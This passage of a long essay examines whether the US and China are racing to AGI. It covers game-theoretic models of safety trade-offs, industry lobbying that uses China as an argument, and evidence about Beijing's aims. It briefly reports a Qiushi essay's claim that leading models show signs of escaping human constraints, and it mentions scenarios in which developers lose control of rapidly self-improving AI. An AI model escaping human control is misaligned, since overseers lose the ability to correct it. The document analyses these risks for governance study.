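By the last row, the prisoner's dilemma has become a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back if the other does too. Katzke and Futerman reach the same conclusion. With the numbers in that row, a country should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that its rival will.

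In the LessWrong post, the danger of losing control is enough by itself to create a trust dilemma. If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, racing against a rival that holds back stops being worthwhile once the chance of losing control passes 10%. The threshold rises to 50% if losing control is only as bad as winning is good.

None of this fully answers the objection. In every row of the table, a country that is sure its rival will race does better by racing too, and the same is true in the LessWrong post unless the winner is certain to lose control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't take a position on what to do in that case, but they note that extinction might be so much worse than domination by a rival that racing would still be a mistake.

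Their main answer is that China's choice depends partly on what the United States does. If the United States races, China is more likely to decide it must race too. If the United States holds back, it can still discourage China from racing through threats, or through offers of cooperation with checks and penalties. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States would do better to hold back if the chance of China building superintelligence were below 10%. An agreement could therefore work even if some risk of cheating remained, as long as that risk was low enough.

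Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are less hopeful about promises. They argue that countries would break an agreement that had no verification or threat of force behind it, because armed forces want many of the same abilities, such as hacking, that would be grounds for a halt. They would rely partly on the threat of sabotage.

A country can also reduce the danger without waiting for its rival. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it share its alignment research, as the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Sharing would help most with methods that take little time, because a country in a hurry might ignore slower ones. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States prepare to withstand whatever happens on the way to AGI, for example by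 making its AI systems more resilient, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

The United States loses much less by holding back if China isn't racing. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought that neither country was yet in a race to AGI. Governments were spending relatively little on the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between the two countries, and many developers published their models for anyone to use.

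## The view that the race is largely an American story

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, argues that the two countries are not racing to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues quote him as writing that the story of such a race, with lasting world dominance as the prize, "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *When the Chips Are Down*, an April 2026 paper he wrote with Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces who spread the story and what they gained from it. Liu's history for Transformer, which Hashim edits, draws on the same research.

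Even if Americans spread the idea of a race for their own purposes, such as lobbying, they could still be right about China. Claims about China's aims therefore need separate evidence.

### Who tells the story, and what for

According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this "was just being used as a sales pitch". In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for an American project of that kind.

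Others used China to argue against regulation. Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate in 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data. He said that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, it would fall behind Chinese competitors that worked under different rules. Two years earlier, Facebook had been courting the Chinese government.

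In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required AI companies to test their most powerful models for safety before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that warned Californians the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The next year the American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, ran television and Facebook advertisements that made a similar case against state AI laws.

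The industry then put money into elections through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI launched one called Leading the Future, which raised more than $100 million. It supports candidates who favour the industry's agenda and opposes policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta started two of its own, which focus on state politics.

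Military suppliers had a more direct interest. Alexandr Wang, a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy*, ran the data company Scale AI when he told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and Palantir, whose chief executive gave similar warnings, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The contracts show that both companies had a motive to give these warnings, but the Pentagon might have bought from them anyway.

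Companies cite the race with China in support of opposite chip policies. Anthropic wants tighter export controls so that the United States can stay ahead, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, says America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". The goal of beating China therefore doesn't help a lawmaker much in choosing between banning chip sales and encouraging them. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on Trump's AI Action Plan, and used it to argue for faster data centre construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules.

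Politicians of both parties repeat the argument. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes the Republican senator Ted Cruz saying that the United States should "outrace" China instead of adopting European-style rules, and the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer warning that a country that falls behind on AI will fall behind everywhere. China is sometimes also used as an example of too much regulation. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of congressional hearings in 2023 and 2024, quotes the head of DeepMedia cautioning against rules like the ones China has adopted. Zuckerberg had worried that Chinese companies would benefit from their country's rules, but both arguments favor lighter regulation in the United States.

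Still, American companies had some basis for their talk of a rivalry. The fear took hold after China published its plan for AI in 2017. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned about the dangers of race rhetoric in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, but they acknowledged that it partly reflected real changes in strategy, including China's ambitions for global leadership.

Not everyone who spread the idea stood to profit from it. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo traces the chip controls partly to AI safety researchers. They had seen compute as a way to stop anyone from misusing advanced AI, but in 2021 and 2022 the focus narrowed to China. Some of the people involved changed their minds about racing. In 2017 Dario Amodei warned that a race between the United States and China could "create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". Transformer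 lists the foundation Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, among the groups that shaped the Biden administration's thinking. Transformer's account is harder to dismiss as an attack on convenient targets because the foundation is its main funder.

Rendall and colleagues compare the industry's lobbying to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and a stake in confrontation exaggerated a foreign threat. The comparison is a good reason to discount what the companies say about China and to examine China directly.

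### What China's leaders say they want

The AI+ Initiative, the Chinese government's most comprehensive plan for AI, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. It calls for using AI in factories, hospitals and offices, mainly to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, does promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but "explore" is cautious wording for a plan that sets priorities for the whole economy.

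In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a House committee that Chinese policymakers aren't trying to achieve AGI. Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, thinks they want a general-purpose technology that will strengthen many industries. China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

The heads of some Chinese companies are more ambitious. Leaders of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. But the usual Chinese term for AGI translates more literally as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so it can suggest a technology with uses in many industries more than a machine that surpasses humans.

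Chinese scientists also disagree about how to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, think that a true AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world. Chan reports that AI for robots is a major priority in the five-year plan and a key target of a new $138 billion state investment fund. Most observers take this as a sign that China is pursuing practical uses instead of AGI, but if Zhu and Yao are right, the work on robots could be a path to AGI.

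China's leaders might also keep quiet about their real aims. NIPP (2026), a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argues that China knows it is behind in the most advanced models and chips. It would therefore gain by slowing everyone else down while it tries to speed up. A government with that strategy would have good reason to talk about safety and not superintelligence. But on this reading, almost anything Beijing says, and even its silence, can count as evidence of racing. China's purchases and construction are harder to fake than its statements.

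### Money, computing power and the H200

Zhipu had raised about $2 billion by early 2026, including the proceeds of its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Among larger companies, Chan compares Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, with the roughly $80 billion Microsoft spent in 2025.

The gap is inconsistent with the idea that China is outspending the United States in an all-out contest to build AGI. It is weaker evidence of what Chinese companies want to do. Chan attributes their different approach partly to government priorities and partly to a shortage of capital and advanced chips. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that betting everything on huge amounts of compute wouldn't make sense for Chinese developers, who have so little of it. They might choose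 differently if they had more chips and money.

Beijing's use of the chips it already has is better evidence. A government that wanted to reach AGI first could divert computing power from other users to a single project, and Transformer reports no concerted move by Beijing to do so. This is strong evidence against a secret Chinese Manhattan Project, but weaker evidence against a race between companies, since Washington hasn't pooled American compute either.

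American and Chinese decisions about Nvidia's H200 chip are hard to reconcile with either country racing to AGI. In December 2025, the Trump administration decided to allow sales of this powerful AI chip to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take the decision as a sign that the United States has not consistently behaved as if it were racing. Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip. If both governments had believed that AGI was a year or two away and would decide who dominated the world, Washington would have kept the H200 at home and Beijing would have bought as many as it could.

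Beijing's reluctance makes more sense as part of a longer contest over chips, because every H200 that a Chinese company buys is one fewer sale for Huawei. Chan does see China racing in chips, and describes a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build nearly every part of the supply chain at home, with Huawei coordinating the factories and toolmakers. Nvidia had at least 90% of China's AI chip market before 2023, but by 2025 Chinese chips made up nearly 41% of it.

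China is racing to become independent of American suppliers. Success wouldn't commit it to building superintelligence, but would remove one of the main obstacles if Beijing later decided to try. The H200 episode is therefore good evidence of how urgent Beijing thinks AGI is now, but weak evidence of what it will want in 2030.

### The autumn of 2026

Since then, the Chinese government has begun to treat AI more like a strategic technology. On 16 October 2026 it published a draft list of new export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes the list as the latest in a series of moves to keep tools that Beijing considers vital to national security and to its competition with Washington. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) presents it as routine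 administration that isn't aimed at any country.

The draft weakens one argument against the existence of a race. Rendall and colleagues observed that neither side had yet imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, but China now proposes more of both. Earlier signs included a Reuters report, cited in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States.

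According to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a report by the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, the draft controls would ban outright the export of core technology for large models trained on sensitive national data, and for AI agents that work in defence, central government or critical infrastructure. Foreigners could still use Chinese models over the internet. AsiaOne reports an exemption for technology that developers have already published openly, so Chinese companies could keep giving many of their models away. A government that thought it was guarding the path to superintelligence would probably stop them. The draft looks more like an attempt to protect state secrets and valuable know-how, though Beijing could tighten the controls later.

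A month after the draft came out, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on the dangers of advanced AI. Its author warned that leading models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals at odds with what people want and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) quotes Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

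Chinese discussion of advanced AI and its risks predates the *Qiushi* essay. Rendall and colleagues cite an October 2025 NBC News report that China was beginning to talk about superintelligence. Two months before the essay, The Straits Times reported in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) that Chinese policymakers were already preparing for some of the risks that worried American researchers. Company leaders have also become bolder. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improving AI "a very plain idea". The LessWrong author's impression is that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence.

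Americans, then, are no longer the only people talking about an intelligence explosion. But the *Qiushi* author describes it as a danger, not as a prize that China must win, and doesn't call for a slowdown. Some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy. Beijing has to take superintelligence seriously before it has a reason either to race for it or to sign an agreement limiting it. The essay makes both more likely, but it contains little evidence of which Beijing would choose.

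By late 2026, China had companies that wanted AGI and a government in a hurry to make its own chips, but there was still no public sign of a state project to reach superintelligence first.

### Whether AI is a technology anyone can win

In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, an Astral Codex Ten post written before GPT-5 existed, the blogger Scott Alexander questions whether the idea of a race makes sense. He notes that Thomas Edison got rich from electricity, but his descendants don't rule the world, and every developed country has electricity now. Much the same happened with cars and computers. Their pioneers made fortunes and some cities became industrial centres, but the balance of power between countries stayed about the same.

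Alexander thinks people remember the race for nuclear weapons because a country either has them or doesn't. After the United States invented the atomic bomb, its enemies had only ordinary bombs, because an atomic bomb has no slightly worse version. Its stealth bombers gave it a smaller advantage, since its enemies had planes that were only slightly worse and less stealthy. Alexander expects AI to be like the stealth bomber in all but the most extreme scenarios, so a country two years behind would have somewhat worse AI instead of none.

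Alexander allows two exceptions. If misaligned AI could destroy humanity, developers who care about alignment might want to reach the dangerous level before those who don't. He thought this had no practical importance when he wrote, because nobody knew how to align such a system, and he would rather have everyone cooperate on a solution once somebody found one. The other exception is an extremely fast takeoff, in which AI improves itself so quickly that a six-month lead gives a developer fusion power and starships overnight. But its makers would then have no chance to test each version before the next one arrived, and Alexander expects them to lose control.

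He complains that many people contradict themselves. They dismiss alignment because AI is just another technology, then say there is no time for it because the United States has to win. If AI is like electricity, losing a year to safety work would do little harm, and if it isn't, alignment matters more than almost anything.

This is a fair criticism of politicians who want lighter rules to win the race but don't expect superintelligence. It doesn't apply to Aschenbrenner, who expects a fast takeoff and wants a lead so that there will be time for alignment. Alexander also says little about intermediate cases, in which AI might speed up research enough for a six-month lead to grow into two years but still leave developers time to test each version. Anthropic's argument for a long lead depends on something like this. Alexander also admits that even an ordinary technology might decide the outcome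 of a badly timed war.

Arbel and Tokson give evidence that a lead in AI is hard to keep. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason through a problem at length, and revealed little about how it worked. But competitors could see that the approach succeeded, and that was enough for them to know where to put their effort. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which used the same kind of reasoning. When knowledge spreads like this, a leader that speeds up also speeds up its rivals.

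They acknowledge that some technological leads have lasted for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips. Those leads depend on factories, huge investments and skills that are hard to write down. The American lead in compute is partly of this kind, and R1 is stronger evidence for the spread of methods than for the spread of computing power.

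Arbel and Tokson agree that AI capable of improving itself could make a lead last, but only if the improvements compound exponentially. They doubt that this will happen, because so far each equal step in performance has taken a much larger increase in computing power than the one before. Hardware and electricity would then limit progress, and Chan says that in four years China has built as much new generating capacity as the whole American grid has. If Arbel and Tokson are wrong about compounding, Alexander's exception for a fast takeoff applies, as does his warning that nobody would control it.

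### How the story could come true

A false belief that the United States and China are racing could lead them to race. Arbel and Tokson describe how this would happen through what international relations scholars call a security dilemma, in which steps that one country takes to protect itself look like threats to the other. American officials who believe in the race spend more on AI and restrict what China can buy. Chinese officials conclude that the United States is trying to dominate them and respond in kind. The Americans then take the response as proof that they were right.

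Something like this has already happened with chips. Chan says that American controls under Trump and then Biden "sent shockwaves" through the Chinese state and made self-sufficiency a priority. China had already announced in 2014 that it wanted to lead the world in chips by 2030, but the controls made that goal urgent. They also gave Chinese AI developers a reason to work closely with Huawei, which many of them had previously been able to ignore.

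The evidence that talk of a race is pushing China towards superintelligence itself is thinner. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant said the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. This is only one remark, but it shows how American language could weaken the people in Beijing whom Washington most needs. American advocates of cooperation face the same problem. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared on a panel with two Chinese scientists in 2026 to call for international rules, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials.

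Triolo worries about Taiwan and its chip factories. If Beijing came to believe both that the first country to reach AGI would dominate the world and that American companies were close, it might move against Taiwan when it otherwise wouldn't have.

Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports similar concerns from a collection of essays published at Cambridge University in June 2026. The contributors think the arms race framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can be self-fulfilling.

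Dropping the story of a race with China wouldn't end all the pressure to hurry. A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes the actual race to AGI as one between mostly American companies. They would still want to beat each other if nobody mentioned China. But they would lose what Arbel and Tokson call a "convenient alibi" for neglecting safety, and governments would find it easier to regulate them.

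The story will also become harder to challenge. If China did start a crash programme to build superintelligence, the Americans who had warned of one would by then be right, and it would be almost impossible to show that their warnings had helped cause it.

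## What models of a race predict about safety

Game theorists have tried to work out how careful the United States and China would each be in a race to AGI, using mathematical models in which each side does whatever serves it best, given what the other is doing. These models can show which features of a race lead the two sides to cut corners, and which remedies could backfire. They can't be used to estimate how dangerous AI is, because the modeler has to assume a level of danger. Nearly all the models also assume a safety-performance trade-off, in which a developer gives up speed or power by being careful.

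### How a lead buys safety

Much of the later work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

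A team gets 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival builds a safe AI, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care which team builds it, and at e = 1 a rival's safe AI is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the second is behind by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by setting its own safety just below s − D. It would then win and avoid disaster with a probability of about s − D, so that is what the gamble is worth. If it lets the leader win instead, it gets 1 − e with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e). The second team therefore undercuts the leader when

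s − D > s(1 − e), or more simply, s > D/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses D/e, or 1 if D/e is greater than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. With D = 0.2, it produces these results:

| Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (s) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

In the middle row, the second team would have to cut its safety to 0.3 to win. Letting the leader win is worth 0.5 × 0.6, which is also 0.3, so the second team gains nothing by cutting its safety.

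A lead of D = 0.2 is a fifth of the delay that complete safety would cause. If complete safety delayed a developer by ten months, the lead would be two months.

The formula supports part of Aschenbrenner's argument, since a longer lead makes the leader safer. But halving enmity improves safety as much as doubling the lead, and a policy that doubled both would leave safety unchanged. Chip controls could have a similar effect if they slowed China down but also made each country more afraid of the other's victory. Aschenbrenner's proposed promise not to interfere in China's affairs would lower enmity if Beijing believed it.

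The leader in this model gains nothing from winning by a wide margin, so it spends its whole lead on safety. A real leader might prefer to keep some of that lead.

The result also depends on how much safety reduces performance. Armstrong and colleagues assume that each unit of safety reduces performance by one unit. If it reduced performance by only half a unit, the second team would have to give up twice as much safety to close the same gap, and the leader could maintain twice as much. In the middle row, the leader's safety would rise from 0.5 to 1. Some safety work may not reduce performance, because it makes an AI system more useful as well as safer. Training a system to follow instructions is a plausible example. No team would skimp on that, even in a close race, so the model applies only to precautions that slow a developer down, such as waiting for test results.

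### Luck, and what each side knows

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with the best score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so a better score only makes winning more likely. How much more likely depends on what the paper calls the decisiveness of the race. When decisiveness is extremely high, the leader's safety is again the smaller of 1 and D/e. When it is low, cutting corners does little to raise a side's chance of winning, and if luck decides almost everything, both sides choose complete safety.

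In the model that Roussel and colleagues use to study a mutual pause, racing likewise improves a country's odds of winning less when the technology is more uncertain. If two countries are evenly matched and only one races, that country's chance of winning rises from 50% to 82% when the model's measure of uncertainty is 0.1, but only to 57% when it is 0.5.

Hype could therefore be dangerous even if it is wrong, because leaders who think the path to AGI is short and clear will expect to gain more by cutting corners on safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the United States could forecast how long a bomb would take, and it greatly increased its spending.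 It later went ahead with the first test despite fears that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. The example fits the model, but the United States was also at war by 1942, which alone would explain much of the hurry.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information about capability can make a race more dangerous. They compared teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when enmity is 1 and each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2.

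| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows nothing about any team's capability, including its own, has no particular reason to gamble on safety, but a team that knows it is weak does, because it probably won't win otherwise. If everyone's capability is public, the danger comes from races in which the top two teams are close, since each knows that a small cut in safety could decide the result.

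Whether it is safer for teams to know each other's capabilities depends on the race. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 0.5, two teams that know only their own capability have a 78% chance of disaster, compared with 67% if everything is public. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the answer also depends on how much luck affects who wins. In a highly decisive race between bitter enemies, where luck plays little part, it is safer if neither side knows the other's capability. Sharing that information makes a less decisive race safer, because weak competitors can see that cutting corners won't be enough.

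The paper applies its model to four Cold War cases. One is the supposed missile gap, which began in 1957 when Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force had no way to check. By 1961 the United States had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The second case is the first satellite, which the Soviet Union also launched in 1957. Everyone could see that the two countries were close, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. In the third case, South Africa hid its nuclear weapons programme, and no rival raced to match it. The fourth is countries that have publicly accepted that they are far behind in nuclear weapons, which have mostly been content with peaceful nuclear technology. These cases show how the model is supposed to work, but they can't test it because they were picked to fit it.

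The United States and China are in a mixture of these situations. Anyone can test a model that a company has released, but outsiders know much less about the models it is developing internally. Better information could reduce the pressure to race if it showed that one country was far ahead, but might increase it if the two were level, unless they also had an agreement that the information helped enforce.

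### When a close race is safer

In the *Racing to the Precipice* model, a closer race is always more dangerous when information is public. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found in a draft paper, *Safety Not Guaranteed: International Races for Risky Technologies*, that a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader.

The main difference is that states in this model learn as they go. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge, with some chance of moving up a level in every period. It can wait, deploy the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version improves a state's odds of winning but carries a higher risk of disaster. A state that reaches the top level can use the technology safely.

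A state that is one level behind has no weaker version to fall back on, so to compete now it has to deploy a system it barely understands. Once it catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better, at less risk of disaster. A capable country that is desperate not to lose can therefore be more dangerous when it is behind than when it has caught up.

The state that is behind may gamble by deploying its less advanced technology before it is safe. Stafford and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, this choice depends on enmity multiplied by the chance that deploying the technology ends the race, either by winning it or by causing a disaster. If the product is very small, no state deploys anything until it is safe. If it is moderate, the state that is behind waits but would deploy if it caught up, so a close race is riskier. If it is large, the state that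 is behind gambles, and the danger falls when it catches up.

In this model, a longer American lead could make the race either safer or more dangerous. If China fell so far behind that it had little chance of winning, it would probably stop trying to beat the United States to AGI. If it fell only somewhat behind and was very afraid of losing, it might deploy systems it would otherwise have kept testing. The United States might then hurry too, to win before China caused a disaster. Stafford and colleagues suggest that other countries could sometimes make the world safer by helping either the leader or the laggard, but they warn against reading too much into this and think reducing enmity may work better. More enmity never makes the race safer in their model. A related paper, *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), describes a pact that can sometimes enforce itself, in which the leader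 shares some of its discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology.

Safety research can also backfire. In one of the draft's examples, with an enmity of 0.3, both states deploy their most powerful technology at every stage if each use carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster. Between 17% and 20%, the state that is behind waits. Above 20%, the leader waits too, and if the other state catches up, both deploy only the weaker version. Research that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore lead both states to deploy their most powerful technology at every stage instead of holding back. Economists call this risk compensation. A familiar example is drivers who speed up because they are wearing seat belts.

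Larger improvements still help, because once both states are deploying their most powerful technology anyway, every further improvement lowers the risk. For the same reason, safety research is less likely to backfire between bitter enemies, who are already taking the risk. Rendall and colleagues want the United States to share its alignment research with China, but the model is a reason to be careful about sharing a method that makes a dangerous system only somewhat safer.

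These results depend on the model's assumption that both states see each other's level of knowledge at the start of every period. If they couldn't, a state that was level with its rival but believed it was behind might gamble as a laggard would, and the advantage of a close race would disappear.

The model also assumes that the two states learn about safety at the same rate. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the same assumption, but a preliminary extension of its model lets each side choose how much to spend on safety research, so their risks of misalignment can differ. A side that thought its own risk was lower would then have an extra reason to win the race.

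### When both sides can hold back

Neither of these models lets the two sides agree to slow down. In their paper for the think tank RAND, Abraham and colleagues examine when both sides would want such an agreement. In their model, each of two countries either develops AGI at a normal pace or accelerates by spending less effort on reducing risk. The country that gets AGI first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both payoffs fall by c because of the added danger. If only one accelerates, the other still has a chance x, below 50%, of getting AGI first.

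Accelerating while the other country holds back raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 1 − x. It is worth doing if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

If coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and x is 25%, accelerating alone raises the chance of gaining the extra 8 by 25 percentage points, an expected gain of 2. The payoffs depend on whether the shared loss is larger or smaller than this gain.

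| Payoff to one country | Neither accelerates | It accelerates alone | Both accelerate | Only its rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared cost of 1 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Shared cost of 3 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma, and the second is a coordination game, much like the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe. With a cost of 3, a country should hold back only if it thinks its rival has at least a two-in-three chance of doing the same. With a cost of 10, a one-in-five chance is enough.

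Accelerating is the best reply to a rival that accelerates, however large the cost. This follows from the assumption that the full cost falls on both countries as soon as either one accelerates. The second country then adds no cost by joining in, and it gains a chance to win. If a second racer doubled the cost from 3 to 6, a country whose rival was already accelerating would get 1 by holding back and 0 by joining in. It would also do better to hold back if each country bore only the cost of its own acceleration. The claim that a country must race if its rival does therefore depends on how much danger the second racer adds. Abraham and colleagues recognise that changing the assumption about cost would change the game.

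Countries can also change course over time, which makes restraint easier. In the repeated version of the game, AGI might or might not arrive in each round, and each country can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does. For simplicity, this example uses the prisoner's dilemma in the first row and assumes that both strategies have the same payoff until AGI arrives. A country that breaks the agreement gets 7 if AGI arrives before its rival responds, and 5 if it doesn't. Keeping the agreement is worth 6, so cheating is better only if there is more than a 50% chance that AGI will arrive before the rival can react.

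This makes quick detection valuable, and it means an agreement is easier to keep when AGI is still some way off. But cheating becomes more attractive if faster development also brings in more money in the meantime, as it well might for companies selling AI. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, finds that shared risks that build up over time could also create the conditions for cooperation.

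Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can continuously adjust how fast they advance. They had companies in mind but think their results might also apply to the United States and China. In their model, the safe level of capability rises steadily, but more slowly than a firm can advance at full speed. If the leading firm exceeds that level, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits.

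The firms always race when the risk of disaster is low, and keep to the safe level out of self-interest when it is high. At intermediate risk, they might do either, depending on what each expects the other to do. In one illustrative example, safety advances at half of full speed. The firms then always race if the effective hazard (roughly, the average rate at which racing leads to disaster) is below 0.5, always keep to the safe level if it is above 1, and might do either in between.

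So a more dangerous technology can make firms more careful if they know how dangerous it is, but firms that underestimate the risk will race. Firms that start too far beyond the safe level also keep racing, because they would lose too much by stopping to wait. This is a serious limitation if today's AI is already well ahead of anyone's ability to control it.

Hidden progress also makes pacing harder. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a firm sees its rival's new model only when the rival deploys it. At intermediate levels of risk, the firms keep pacing only if that delay is short enough, because a firm that cheats could otherwise build a large lead before its rival notices. At high enough levels of risk, even a long delay doesn't matter, because neither firm wants to go beyond the safe level.

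### Many companies instead of two countries

Most of these models have two players, but each country has several companies developing advanced AI. Adding competitors usually increases the risk. In the table of results from *Racing to the Precipice*, going from two teams to five raises it from 0% to 60% when nobody knows anyone's capability. But extra teams can lower the risk if teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more rivals.

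That model also assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's tests cause one too, both sides became less careful. Each side's precautions then protected it from only part of the danger, so it had less reason to take them.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models several labs in one country during a takeoff, from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its compute to spend on making its AI more capable. In the main example, the labs produce these results:

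| | Compute spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The labs hurry because each counts only its own share of the harm its speed might cause, and because each hopes to take the market from the others. With three labs, Gan finds that the hope of winning the market accounts for 39% to 91% of the difference in risk between racing and following a common rule, depending on which of the two reasons is removed first.

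The direction of these results is more reliable than their size. The 18-month takeoff and the 75% risk come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that three racing labs would spend half their compute on capability, then set the strength of competition to produce that split. If a full-speed takeoff lasted less than about 13 months, no strength of competition would produce it in the model.

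Safety work leads to risk compensation here too. If every lab spent 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%, but the labs would also raise their spending on capability from 50% to 75%. Gan therefore expects safety audits to reduce the risk without slowing the race if they come without a speed limit, as they do in the White House's September 2026 accord with six AI and chip companies.

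In Gan's model, if every lab immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable, none could get ahead, and they would all slow down to the pace set by the common rule. This argument for openness is unusual because people who worry about a race often want more secrecy. But it works only if the labs don't mind who else reads their findings, and the model leaves out foreign rivals, such as the Chinese labs that would benefit if American labs published everything.

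Abraham and colleagues leave out competition between companies because they assume each government decides how fast its own companies develop AI. A government without that control might be unable to keep its side of an agreement.

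## What rivalry has done to the pace and safety of AI so far

Models of an AI race can show how it might make AI less safe, but not whether the rivalry with China has done so. Events since January 2025 provide some evidence. Speed and safety need to be assessed separately, because a government can drop a safety rule that wasn't slowing anyone down, and companies can hurry for reasons unrelated to China.

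### The reasons given in Washington

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Three days later he signed a replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). It made "global AI dominance" official policy and directed officials to suspend or rescind any measures taken under Biden's order that hindered it.

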